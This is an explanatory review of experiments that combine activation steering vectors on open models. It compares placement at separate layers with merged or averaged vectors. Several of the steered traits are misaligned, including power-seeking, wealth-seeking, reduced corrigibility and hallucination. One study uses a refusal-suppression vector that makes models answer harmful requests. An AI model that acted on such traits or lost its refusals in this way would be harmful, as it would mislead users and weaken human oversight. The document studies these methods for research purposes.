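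A fairer test would have given the merged vector coefficients up to 6, or summed the vectors instead of averaging them, though it is uncertain whether Llama would have stayed fluent. When Pai and colleagues raised their merged vector's coefficient from 2 to 5 on the same Llama model, the judge's rating of the answers' detail barely changed at layer 12, from 4.87 to 4.80, but fell from 4.87 to 3.70 at layer 16. Wicaksana and colleagues added their merged vectors at layers between 12 and 16.

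Adding each vector at full strength at its own layer moves the residual stream about as far as adding their sum at one layer. The researchers avoided sums because they feared damaging the model's language, but the same concern applies to separate layers. The paper reports no coherence score for any method, so it is unclear how much each one reduced fluency.

### Early layers on Mistral

To assign the layers, the researchers steered at one layer at a time and measured how accurately that layer separated answers with a trait from answers without it. They assigned each trait the layer where this accuracy peaked, or its next best layer if that one was already assigned to another trait. They assigned the merged vector the layer where its own accuracy peaked.

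| Model, vectors and profile | Separate layers | Merged layer | Separate layers ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unsupervised, Advanced AI Risk | 0, 4, 5, 12 | 14 | 4 of 4 |
| Llama, unsupervised, Misalignment | 11, 12, 14 | 14 | 1 of 3 |
| Llama, supervised, Advanced AI Risk | 10, 11, 12, 31 | 15 | 4 of 4 |
| Llama, supervised, Misalignment | 10, 11, 12 | 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Mistral, unsupervised, Advanced AI Risk | 0, 1, 2, 8 | 13 | 1 of 4 |
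| Mistral, unsupervised, Misalignment | 10, 11, 13 | 13 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral, supervised, Advanced AI Risk | 0, 1, 2, 7 | 8 | 1 of 4 |
| Mistral, supervised, Misalignment | 1, 2, 13 | 13 | 1 of 3 |

Three of the Mistral runs added two or three vectors at layers 0 to 2. In those runs, separate layers beat the merged vector on only 3 of 11 traits, compared with 14 of 17 in the other runs. Separate layers won on every trait in only one Mistral run, the one without such early layers.

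Other studies give reasons to doubt these early layers. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested every layer and found that steering worked best at layers 12 to 16 of Llama 3.1 and 13 to 15 of Mistral. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) found that layer 15 was best in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *But what is your honest answer?* (2025) got its best results with honesty vectors at layers 8 to 13. Steering at very early layers made both honest and dishonest answers improbable, which may be a sign of damaged text. Van der Weij and colleagues found that a vector meant to weaken Llama 2's coding ability strengthened it when applied at layer 0.

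On Llama, 10 of the 14 separate vectors went into layers 10 to 16, compared with only 4 on Mistral. The merged vector was at layer 13 in three of the four Mistral runs, so in two of the runs where separate layers mostly lost, the merged vector was also at a much better depth.

Giving each trait its own layer can force a vector into an unsuitable one. That happened in the four-trait profile on Mistral, where three traits peaked at layer 0 and two had to move, though only to layers 1 and 2. The larger problem was probably the accuracy measure, which favoured layer 0 in the first place. It also gave unstable results. The layers for unsupervised and supervised vectors agreed in only 6 of 14 cases, and for coordinate-other on Llama they were 5 and 31. Tan and colleagues, who chose layers by how well steering worked on validation questions, found nearly the same best layer across many datasets.

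Vectors failing because their own layers were too early can't explain all eight Mistral losses, since three involve vectors at layers 7, 8 and 13. Supervised sycophancy is the clearest case. Its vector was added at layer 13, the same layer as the merged vector, yet its slope was −0.073 with separate layers and 0.358 with merging. The other two vectors were at layers 1 and 2. With unsupervised vectors, the sycophancy vector was also at layer 13, but the other two were at layers 10 and 11, and separate layers did better than merging.

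The vectors at layers 1 and 2 may have interfered with the one at layer 13. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes how a later vector, made from an unsteered model, may no longer point towards its trait once an earlier vector has shifted the activations. This fits the three Mistral losses at layers 7, 8 and 13, which all came after at least two early vectors. Excessive strength would also fit, since using separate layers gave the sycophancy vector three times the strength it had in the mean.

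Llama is a partial counterexample. Its unsupervised wealth-seeking vector was added at layer 0 and two others at layers 4 and 5, yet using separate layers still beat merging the vectors on all four traits. The three traits steered at these early layers had much lower slopes (0.039 to 0.074) than power-seeking at layer 12 (0.216), but they may just be harder to steer.

The reversal for hallucinating might also come from broken text, which the judge would probably rate 3. If unsteered Mistral already invents facts on these prompts and scores above 3, a positive coefficient that broke the text would lower the rating and make the slope negative.

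Wicaksana and colleagues didn't test any of these explanations. They could add each Mistral vector alone at its assigned layer, and then move all of them to layers 10 to 16. If a vector works alone at layer 13 but fails alongside vectors at layers 1 and 2, the early vectors are interfering with it. If it fails alone at the same coefficient, the cause is more likely the coefficient or the vector itself.

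## What happened when both placements were tested on writing style?

Subbiah and colleagues compared the two placements on writing style, and their results seem to be the opposite of the 2024 finding. Vectors at separate layers made the text incoherent, while one type of merged vector kept it readable and expressed the traits about as well. The researchers suggest that steering at separate layers amplifies several traits at once until the output becomes incoherent. However, the vectors at separate layers were probably also much stronger, which could produce the same pattern regardless of placement.

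### A layer and a coefficient for each trait

The traits come from PLUME, a benchmark for models that learn a user's writing preferences, introduced in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025). The model has to summarise a document or write an email about it in the way a particular user likes. Preferences for summaries of encyclopedia articles include rhymes, modern slang and the style of a screenplay.

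Subbiah and colleagues made steering vectors for 36 traits on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model answered general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, under instructions either to show a trait or to avoid it. A judge model filtered out the answers that didn't follow the instructions, and the researchers computed the vectors from the rest.

They then tuned each vector on its own. At layers 16 and 20, they tried whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5 on five randomly chosen questions. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers from 0 to 100 for trait expression and for coherence. Among the settings with an average coherence of at least 75, they kept the one with the highest trait expression. They then tried coefficients within 0.5 of that setting's coefficient, in steps of 0.1, and applied the same rule. The search stopped early if a setting reached 90 for the trait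 and 75 for coherence.

The final coefficient could therefore be anything from 0.5 to 5.5. The rule favors stronger trait expression and requires only a minimum level of coherence, so it tends to pick a coefficient close to the largest that keeps the text acceptably coherent when that vector is used alone. Because the rule uses only five questions, a setting that barely passes on them may fail on others. Even at the tuned settings, some vectors made the text incoherent, more often on Qwen, and others barely produced their trait, more often on Llama.

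Both models' ten most steerable traits included formal tone, informal tone, bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Their ten least steerable traits included rhyme, screenplay style, tweet style, question-and-answer structure, conditional expressions and third-person narration. Subbiah and colleagues think steering works best for traits that shape the whole text, whereas rhyme matters most at the ends of lines.

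A result in *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) fits this idea. A prompt asking for sycophancy changed the activations of Llama 3.2 3B a lot at some tokens and almost not at all at others. A steering vector with a fixed coefficient changes the activations by the same amount at every token, which may suit a formal tone better than a rhyme.

### Four ways to combine the vectors

Subbiah and colleagues compared four methods. In the formulas below, $\alpha_i^*$ is the tuned coefficient for trait $i$.

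With **separate layers**, each vector is added at its own tuned layer with its own tuned coefficient. If both traits have the same tuned layer, the second vector moves down one layer and keeps its coefficient.

**Orthogonalized sum.** This method first removes the part of the second vector that lies along the first, and then adds the two at one layer:

$$v_2^{\perp} = v_2 - (v_2\cdot\hat v_1)\,\hat v_1, \qquad h' = h + \alpha_1^* v_1 + \alpha_2^* v_2^{\perp}$$

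Here $\hat v_1$ is the first vector rescaled to length 1.

**Tuned mean.** This is half the sum of the tuned vectors:

$$h' = h + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\alpha_1^* v_1 + \alpha_2^* v_2\right)$$

**Unit-norm mean.** This method rescales every vector to length 1, takes the mean, and multiplies it by one shared coefficient:

$$h' = h + \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The shared coefficient is twice the average length of the steering vectors at that layer. On Qwen it is 30 at layer 16 and 58 at layer 20, and on Llama it is 4 and 8.

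The orthogonalized sum and the tuned mean apply only when the traits have the same tuned layer. Otherwise, both methods turn into separate-layer injection.

Orthogonalizing protects only the first trait. In the earlier example of two length-1 vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.5, a plain sum pushes each trait by 0.5. The orthogonalized sum pushes the first trait by 1 but the second by only 0.25, because the first vector still opposes the second trait. In practice, the correction may matter little. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* found that removing the overlap between trait vectors this way hardly changed the models' behaviour. This makes the orthogonalized sum a reasonable substitute for the plain sum, which Subbiah and colleagues didn't test.

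### Results with two traits

The researchers tested pairs of traits on the same kind of short questions used in tuning, so a change of task couldn't affect the scores. The table gives each average with its standard error.

| Model and method | Average trait expression | Change from steering each trait alone | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, separate layers | 49.9 ± 3.2 | −26.6 | 40.5 ± 3.2 |
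| Qwen, orthogonalized sum | 46.8 ± 3.7 | −28.5 | 36.8 ± 3.3 |
| Qwen, tuned mean | 45.4 ± 3.6 | −29.9 | 47.9 ± 4.2 |
| Qwen, unit-norm mean, layer 16 | 36.5 ± 3.7 | −40.1 | 97.0 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen, unit-norm mean, layer 20 | 56.4 ± 4.1 | −20.1 | 75.9 ± 3.5 |
| Llama, separate layers | 53.0 ± 3.1 | −18.9 | 47.7 ± 3.4 |
| Llama, orthogonalized sum | 56.5 ± 3.7 | −15.7 | 56.0 ± 4.0 |
| Llama, tuned mean | 52.3 ± 3.6 | −19.9 | 65.0 ± 4.1 |
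| Llama, unit-norm mean, layer 16 | 46.2 ± 4.2 | −25.7 | 94.5 ± 1.0 |
| Llama, unit-norm mean, layer 20 | 49.2 ± 4.7 | −22.7 | 87.6 ± 2.5 |

Every method expressed the traits less strongly than steering each trait alone did. Only the unit-norm means had an average coherence above 75. The unit-norm mean at layer 20 scored higher on coherence than separate layers did, by 35 points on Qwen and 40 on Llama. Both gaps are many times their standard errors. The differences in trait expression between these two methods are small and in opposite directions, so they could easily be chance.

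Subbiah and colleagues also saw one trait dominate the other in many pairs, and thought this was more common with the unit-norm means, which give every vector the same length. The averages support this only on Qwen. On Llama, the tuned mean had the largest gap between the first and second traits, at 61.9 against 42.8.

Separate layers had the smallest gap on both models, 2.8 points on Qwen and 4.5 on Llama. This might be an advantage of separate layers, but the evidence is weak because the averages would also come out equal if the first trait dominated in half the pairs and the second in the other half.

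### Is the placement responsible?

Subbiah and colleagues infer that adding vectors at separate layers amplifies each trait's effect and makes the output incoherent, whereas adding them at the same layer may let the model balance competing effects. If so, steering at one layer should produce more coherent text than steering at separate layers, even with the same coefficients.

Using the same layer did little or nothing to protect coherence when the coefficients were comparable. The best test of this is the orthogonalized sum, which uses the full tuned coefficients, as separate layers do. On Qwen, its coherence was 36.8, slightly below the 40.5 for separate layers. On Llama, it was 56.0 against 47.7, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors if the two scores are independent. Trait expression was also similar, with separate layers 3 points ahead on Qwen and 3.5 behind on Llama.

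The rows may not cover the same pairs of traits, though. Adding the loss back to the average trait expression gives the traits' score when each is steered alone. This score is 75.3 on Qwen and 72.2 on Llama for the orthogonalized sum and the tuned mean, but about 76.5 and 71.9 for separate layers and the unit-norm means. Perhaps the researchers scored the orthogonalized sum and the tuned mean only on pairs with a shared tuned layer. If they scored all pairs, part of each of those rows is separate-layer injection, which would make the methods look more alike than they are.

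Even for pairs with a shared tuned layer, the two placements differed by only one layer, so the model had little opportunity to process the first vector before the second was added. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) added trained reasoning vectors to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured the resulting shift one layer later. The shift at individual tokens had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the average shift, so it pointed in much the same direction at every token. If style vectors behave similarly, adding two of them one layer apart is close to adding their sum at one layer.

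However, adjacent layers aren't interchangeable. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), a steering direction typically had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with its counterpart two layers away. Moving a vector even one layer from where it was tuned may therefore make it fit less well. This problem wouldn't arise if the two traits had different tuned layers to begin with.

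### How strong was each push?

The coefficients of the unit-norm means multiply vectors of length 1, so they aren't directly comparable to the tuned values of 1 to 5. On Qwen at layer 20, the coefficient of 58 is twice the average length of the original vectors, so that length is about 29. With two traits, each vector gets half the coefficient, or 29, so it is added at about its original length, as if the unnormalized vector had a coefficient of 1. With four traits, each gets a quarter, or 14.5, which is about half its original length.

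The other methods start from the tuned coefficients. The next table shows an example in which every tuned coefficient is 3, the vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and the layers in between leave them unchanged. Values are multiples of the natural length of one vector.

| Method | Push on each of two traits | Total for two | Push on each of four traits | Total for four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
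| Separate layers or orthogonalized sum | 3 | 4.24 | 3 | 6 |
| Tuned mean | 1.5 | 2.12 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Unit-norm mean | 1 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 1 |

In this example, separate layers move the residual stream three times as far as the unit-norm mean with two traits, and six times as far with four. These ratios depend on the tuned coefficients. If the coefficients averaged 1, separate layers and the unit-norm mean would have equal strength with two traits, and strength couldn't explain the difference in coherence. A search for the strongest trait expression above a coherence limit is likely to choose larger coefficients for many traits, but its early stopping rule may keep them lower for the easiest traits.

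Steering strength also explains fairly well how the methods rank on coherence. On both models, coherence is lowest for the methods with full tuned coefficients, higher for the tuned mean, and highest for the unit-norm means. We would expect this order from total steering strength alone if the tuned coefficients average more than 2.

Other experiments have found the same trade-off with a single vector at a single layer. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) describes steering fiction between calm and stormy passages, at strengths from 5% to 50% of the residual stream's norm. Strong steering in the middle layers changed the style most, but coherence fell as the strength increased.

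Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, give a mathematical account of this cost. In their simplified model, the increase in prediction loss is proportional to the square of the coefficient when the coefficient is small:

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx k\alpha^2$$

Here $\Delta \mathrm{CE}$ is the increase in cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and $k$ depends on the vector and the data. They saw the same U-shape around zero in real language models. For larger coefficients, the loss levels off because the output no longer depends on the prompt. If the square rule also held for combined vectors, a push three times as large would do nine times the damage. The pushes in the writing experiment may be too large for the rule to hold exactly, but damage could still grow much faster than the size of the push.

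Excessive strength at separate layers might also explain why the unit-norm mean at layer 20 produced about as much trait expression with weaker steering. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that strong steering sometimes makes punctuation more likely than words related to the concept, which degrades the text and can make the concept less present in it. If the same happened here, steering at separate layers may have exceeded the strength beyond which trait expression stops increasing.

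### A result that strength doesn't explain

The tuned mean's low coherence is harder to explain by steering strength. The mean of two vectors is never longer than the longer of the two, so the tuned mean moves the residual stream no farther than the longer tuned vector would alone. If the vectors are perpendicular and equally long, it moves the stream only 71% as far. The researchers chose each vector's coefficient to keep coherence at 75 or above, yet the tuned mean scored 47.9 on Qwen and 65.0 on Llama.

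One possible reason is that the tuned coefficients were already too high. The search tried up to about 20 settings per trait on just five questions, so the chosen setting could easily have passed by luck. Overly high coefficients would fit the incoherent text that some single vectors produced on Qwen. Two styles together may also be harder for the model to handle than one style at the same strength. For example, rhymes and bullet points may conflict even if their vectors don't. If the tuned-mean scores include pairs with different tuned layers, injecting the vectors at full strength at separate layers may also have lowered those scores.

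Measuring coherence with each vector applied alone on the same test questions would help distinguish these explanations. If single vectors also scored around 50 on Qwen, the tuning would be the cause, but if they stayed above 75, combining the traits would itself be lowering coherence.

The layer also matters. On Qwen, moving the unit-norm mean from layer 16 to layer 20 raised trait expression by 20 points and lowered coherence by 21, although each vector was added at about its natural length at both layers. The vectors at layer 20 are about twice as long, but the residual stream may also be longer there. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends setting the steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream's length, which makes strengths easier to compare between models. The same measure would show whether steering at layer 20 was stronger relative to the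 activations it changed.

### Three and four traits

To test more traits at once, Subbiah and colleagues returned to PLUME's summaries and emails. GPT-4o rated how well each text followed each preference, from −2 to 2, and they averaged the ratings. Trait expression fell with every method as they added traits, and with four traits most methods averaged zero or less. A plain summary would probably also score below zero with a user who wants rhymes and slang, so a negative score doesn't necessarily mean that steering made the text follow the preferences less.

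Coherence rose with more traits only when using the unit-norm means, while the other methods became incoherent. The change in strength could cause this difference. Under the assumptions of the table above, going from two traits to four reduces the total push of the unit-norm mean from 1.41 to 1, but increases the push from separate layers from 4.24 to 6.

The unit-norm mean at layer 20 gave the best balance of expression and coherence on Qwen, while the tuned mean seemed best on Llama. But with four traits, the tuned mean is rarely a pure mean. If each trait is equally likely to have layer 16 or layer 20 as its tuned layer, all four share a layer only one time in eight. In the other cases, the method's rule is to use separate layers. Separate-layer injection also departs from its tuning, because the four vectors have only two tuned layers between them and at least two must move to other layers.

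The researchers had tuned the vectors on short questions, so these tests also changed the task. Even single vectors often worked less well on the PLUME tasks, especially in summaries. The low scores with four traits may therefore come partly from vectors that didn't transfer to the new tasks.

### What remains of the conclusion

On these two models, the mean of unit-length vectors was the only method that kept the text coherent with two traits. At layer 20, it caused little or no loss of trait expression compared with separate layers. It is therefore a good starting point for combining style vectors without much tuning. The results also show that coefficients tuned for single vectors can be far too high when the vectors are used together.

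The claim that separate layers cause incoherence has much less support, because the same-layer method with the same coefficients was about as incoherent on Qwen and only somewhat more coherent on Llama. The results also don't show that separate layers are harmless, since many of the pairs may have been only one layer apart and all the full-strength methods were probably too strong.

The different measurements also help explain why this experiment seems to conflict with the one by Wicaksana and colleagues. In both experiments, the merged mean was probably weaker than the vectors at separate layers. Wicaksana and colleagues scored only the traits, so weak steering counted against merging, whereas Subbiah and colleagues also scored coherence, where weak steering is an advantage.

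A fairer comparison would multiply all the tuned coefficients by a common factor, sweep that factor from 0 to 1 for each placement, and plot trait expression against coherence. The plot would show which placement gives more of the trait for the same loss of coherence. Heyman and Vandeputte make a similar comparison for single traits by looking at results among highly coherent outputs. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses equally strong pushes in every condition, so that only the directions differ. For writing style, the traits would also need tuned layers several layers apart, because a one-layer gap hardly tests the effect of separation.

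## When has plain addition of steering vectors worked?

Since 2024, several groups have steered two or three behaviours at once by adding a separately made vector for each. Some added the vectors at one layer, some gave each vector its own layer, and some added every vector at every layer. Each placement has worked at least once, so a success with separate layers doesn't show that the separation was necessary. Showing that would require a second run with the same vectors and strengths at a shared layer, and none of the six experiments below reports one.

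### Three successes from 2024

Wicaksana and colleagues took their supervised vectors from BiPO, a training method that Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*. Cao, Zhang and colleagues also ran a short test in which they summed two BiPO vectors at layer 15 of Llama 2 7B Chat. They combined power-seeking with wealth-seeking, and the "corrigible-less" trait with hallucination. GPT-4 rated the model's written answers for each trait on a scale from 1 to 4.

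| Trait | No steering | Its own vector | Sum of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.67 | 2.38 | 2.67 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.46 | 1.89 | 2.30 |
| Corrigible-less | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| Hallucination | 1.37 | 2.64 | 3.24 |

All four traits were stronger with the sum than with their own vector alone. If the vectors in a pair had independent effects, adding the second wouldn't change the first trait's score, so they seem to have strengthened each other's effects. Power-seeking and wealth-seeking are similar goals, so their vectors may point in partly the same direction, but this is less likely for the other pair. Each vector may also make the model more likely to say yes, which could raise the ratings for several traits at once. Without steering, the model answered that it wouldn't personally aspire to be President of the United States. With the hallucination vector added, it agreed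 that NATO is a rock band.

This result narrows down why none of the eight merged vectors in the 2024 study of five behaviours had much effect on wealth-seeking. Van der Weij and colleagues also merged vectors at layer 15 of Llama 2 7B Chat, but sharing that layer can't be the whole reason, because the wealth-seeking effect survived there in Cao and colleagues' sum. Cao and colleagues, however, combined two vectors instead of five and scored written answers instead of two-option questions. They had also trained each vector at this layer with coefficients of 1 and −1, so the sum used each one at its training strength. When Wicaksana and colleagues later averaged four BiPO vectors, including these two, they saw almost no effect on either trait. Averaging weakens each vector, but they also used newer models, so the weakening may not be the only cause.

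Cao and colleagues also used the MMLU benchmark to check whether steering harmed the model's general knowledge. Accuracy stayed between 45.4% and 46.0%, but they ran this check only on single vectors.

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, steered Mistral 7B Instruct towards a language such as Italian or Chinese and, at the same time, towards either informal or less safe answers. They made a separate vector for every attention head, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, rather than for the residual stream as a whole. Because they steered both properties at the same heads in every layer, this amounts to same-layer addition repeated throughout the model.

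Their main method resets the strength at every token. The model predicts the next token twice, once without steering and once with the vector at strength 2. The researchers measure how much the two predictions differ (by their KL divergence) and use this as the strength, up to a maximum of 2. Once the answer is in Italian, the two predictions hardly differ, so the strength falls towards zero. In practice it dropped sharply after the first few tokens.

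This method gave the best balance of steering and fluency in most of the two-property tests. At strengths of 1 to 1.5, simpler schedules also steered both properties with little loss of fluency. Putting worked examples in the prompt worked less well, because the output was in the target language but mostly lacked the other property.

Some steering had to continue past the first token. In a test of language alone, Scalena and colleagues asked the model to name two desert biomes and steered only the first token towards Italian. The model began with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued in English, writing "Due to the arid climate".

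The third success used separate layers. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) made vectors for instructions such as "answer in JSON" or "use only lowercase letters". On prompts that didn't state the instruction, adding one format vector raised compliance from about 10% to about 30%. They then steered Phi-3 Mini toward two instructions at once, adding each vector at the layer where it had worked best alone. They paired a format instruction with a length instruction, and lowercase with avoiding a given word. Compliance with both instructions improved in both tests.

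They chose separate layers because van der Weij and colleagues had found merging largely unsuccessful, and did not test merging themselves, so their result is not a second, independent finding that separate layers are better. They also expected conflicting instructions to need more careful balancing.

Their way of setting the strength may have helped too. For format instructions, they measured how far the residual stream already pointed in the instruction's direction and added only what was missing:

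$$c = \bar z - h\cdot u$$

Here $u$ is the unit vector in the instruction's direction, $h$ is the current residual stream, and $\bar z$ is the average of $h\cdot u$ over prompts that contain the instruction. If that average is 10 and the current value of $h\cdot u$ is 4, the coefficient is $10 - 4 = 6$. If another vector added at an earlier layer has lowered the current value to 2, the coefficient rises to 8 to compensate.

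With this rule, adding vectors at separate layers has an advantage, because the later coefficient can correct for the earlier vector. Two vectors added at the same layer would not correct for each other, because both coefficients would be computed from the same stream. Separate layers lose this advantage when the coefficients are fixed, as they were for length in Stolfo and colleagues' work and are throughout most other experiments.

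### Language early, conciseness in the middle

In September 2026, Kang and colleagues tested separate layers on a larger scale. They used four models, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion, and steered three attributes:

- the language of the answer, with nine target languages besides English
- conciseness
- refusal suppression, which makes a model less likely to decline harmful requests

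The researchers first tuned each attribute alone, trying five strengths at each of four layers. Language worked best at the earliest layer. At the latest, its score was close to zero on every model at every strength. The other two attributes generally worked best at the second of the four, a little before the middle of the model. The researchers kept these settings when they combined the vectors. The strengths in this table apply to vectors of length 1.

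| Model | Language: layer and strength | Conciseness: layer and strength | Layers between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6, strength 4 | 14, strength 6 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16, strength 4 | 36, strength 8 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10, strength 40 | 22, strength 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12, strength 80 | 28, strength 80 | 16 |

The vectors were 8 to 20 layers apart, which makes this a much better test of separation than the earlier experiments with vectors at neighbouring layers. Some of the best settings were at the edge of the search range, such as the earliest layer tried for language and the highest strength tried on Qwen2.5-32B, so better settings may lie outside it.

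Each attribute has a score from 0 to 1. The language score is the share of answers that a classifier assigns to the target language with more than 95% confidence. The conciseness score is the fraction by which the answer is shorter than a reference answer. A safety classifier scores refusal suppression. A judge model also rates whether each answer is coherent and relevant to the question. The researchers combine these scores with a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any score is low, so a combination of vectors can't do well by achieving one attribute and losing the other. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25.

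For comparison, they put the same requests in the prompt, such as "Answer in German. The answer should be brief."

| Combination | Average result against prompting | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Language and refusal suppression | Higher on all four models | Largest lead on Llama-3.1-70B, widest spread between languages on Llama-3.1-8B |
| Language and conciseness | Generally lower on all four models | Best on Qwen2.5-14B, worst on Llama-3.1-8B |
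| All three | Higher on all four models | More variable than either pair |

Steering beats prompting with three attributes but not with language and conciseness alone, probably because prompting works much less well when one of the attributes is refusal suppression. Chat models are trained to follow requests for a short answer in German, but also to refuse harmful requests, and Kang and colleagues note that the prompted models often refused. These refusals lower the prompting score in both combinations that include refusal suppression, regardless of how well the vectors work together.

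The three-way test also measures conciseness differently. For every model tested, the reference answers come from Llama-3.1-8B steered for language and refusal suppression. A model that naturally writes less than Llama-3.1-8B therefore gets some credit for conciseness even if the conciseness vector does nothing.

Comparing a combination with its own parts is a better test of interference. On Qwen2.5-32B, adding refusal suppression lowered the score below that of language steering alone in only two languages, German and Russian. The combined score also includes one more component, which could lower it even without interference. In the other languages, the language vector seems to have lost little or none of its effect.

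Answers steered with combined vectors could still be poor. The researchers' examples of success include Llama-3.1-8B's German answer to a question about how vaccination works and what herd immunity is. In translation, it reads, "Vaccines protect against infections: – No infection: No illness, no pain." The answer is short and in German, but it is ungrammatical and doesn't mention herd immunity.

### Did the separation help?

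Kang and colleagues report no same-layer control for either pair. Adding the language and conciseness vectors together at layer 6 of Llama-3.1-8B, and then together at layer 14, would have tested whether using separate layers mattered. Without those runs, the good results with language and refusal suppression show only that adding vectors at separate layers can work.

Their explanation is no reason to prefer separate layers either. They suggest that the vectors combine well because they are nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular vectors don't cancel when added at one layer, so this would be a reason to expect same-layer addition to work as well.

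The tuning results give a better argument for using different layers. If language can be steered only in the earlier part of the model and conciseness works best near the middle, a shared layer has to be a compromise. This supports putting each vector at a suitable depth, so two attributes with the same best layer could share it.

Conciseness and refusal suppression use the same layer on all four models. The researchers didn't test them as a pair, but the three-way test includes both. That test adds their vectors at the middle layer and the language vector at an earlier one, so it mixes same-layer addition with separate layers. Its success suggests that sharing a layer didn't ruin either attribute, but the evidence is weak because prompting was such an easy baseline to beat and the conciseness measure had changed.

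How Kang and colleagues chose the strengths may matter as much as the layers. They used the full strength from the single-attribute tests, as Subbiah and colleagues did with writing styles, yet they had far less trouble with incoherent text. Subbiah and colleagues required only a minimum level of coherence, whereas Kang and colleagues chose the setting with the best harmonic mean of attribute expression and relevance. They would therefore reject a setting that expressed the attribute slightly more but made the text much less relevant. This probably made a second vector less likely to push the text into incoherence. The attributes also differ, and a language may be easier to combine with another request than rhyme is with bullet points.

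### 171 pairs at one layer

In the broadest test of same-layer addition, Zeng, Emami and Choi (*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, July 2026) steered Qwen3-8B with every pair of 19 traits, including humorous, sarcastic, optimistic, angry and sycophantic. They added both vectors at layer 20, each with a coefficient of 2.5, the highest they had used for single vectors. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100.

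A pair counted as constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. In a dominant pair, one trait stayed above 50 while the other fell by more than 20 points. In a destructive pair, both fell by more than 20 points. There were 64 constructive, 67 dominant and 40 destructive pairs.

The outcome depended heavily on whether the model already showed the traits without steering. Three of the 19 traits were "natural", meaning they scored at least 70 unsteered and gained at most 10 points from their vector. The other 16 were "steerable", meaning they started lower and gained at least 10 points.

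| Pair | Number of pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

The model mostly shows a natural trait even without its vector, so a pair that contains one is an easier test. Only the last row is limited to pairs in which each vector has to produce a trait that the model would otherwise lack. Adding the vectors at one layer worked for 35 of those 120 pairs, or 29%.

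Adding the vectors at separate layers wouldn't necessarily have worked better. Some of these traits conflict in meaning, so an answer can hardly be fully humorous and fully somber, or apathetic and charismatic, wherever the vectors are added. The total strength was also high, because both vectors had the maximum coefficient. Zeng and colleagues didn't test the pairs at lower coefficients, and some of the 40 destructive pairs might work at the same layer with smaller ones.

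Using separate layers is also less useful for these traits than it was for language and conciseness. In Qwen3-8B, the best layers for single traits were close together, most often layer 20 and next most often layer 25, so the researchers used one shared layer. Giving two traits separate layers would often move one of them away from its best layer, the opposite of what happened with language and conciseness.

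### Every vector at every layer

In October 2026, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues reported much worse results for plain addition in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*. Three of them had also worked on the September study. Their baseline adds each vector at every layer, with one constant strength that they tuned for each attribute alone. They tested 126 pairings of nine languages with 14 behavioural directions, such as formal, humorous or truthful, on nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

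Their own method adds the same directions at the same layers but varies the strength. A small trained function, called a gate, takes the residual stream at each layer as input and sets the coefficient for that layer and token. The researchers trained the gates either separately for each attribute or together for each pair. The scores are again harmonic means, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Average score for pairs |
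|---|---|
| Constant strength at every layer | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

Steering at constant strength came closest to prompting when the target language was English, at 70.6 against 73.3. It did worst with Arabic, at 26.5 against 69.2. English is probably the easiest target because the models already tend to answer in it, so the language vector needs to change their output less.

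Adding a second vector also badly damaged general knowledge. On two Llama models, average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks was 70.7% without steering and 62.3% with one constant vector. It fell to 41.6% with two vectors and 39.2% with three. Guessing would give about 31%, so two vectors removed most of the measurable knowledge, and accuracy had little room to fall further with a third.

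The vectors mostly added to the total displacement, so cancellation doesn't seem to be the cause. Gurgurov and colleagues divided the length of the combined push by the sum of the separate lengths. With constant strengths on Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio averaged 0.74 across pairs and triples. Two equal, perpendicular pushes would give 0.71, and two equal, opposite ones would give 0.

The low score for pairs is more likely due to too much total strength. A vector added at every layer can build up across layers, and a constant tuned for one attribute allows for that vector's build-up but not for a second vector's. Even with single attributes, constant strength did worse than the gates on all nine models, by between 1.3 and 21.9 points. The low score for pairs is therefore partly a weakness of constant-strength steering and not only a result of combining vectors.

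Scalena and colleagues had also added their vectors throughout the model, with better results. But they changed the output of individual attention heads, used different vectors for successive tokens, and chose the vectors' strengths by looking at two properties together. The difference in results therefore doesn't show that steering at every layer must fail.

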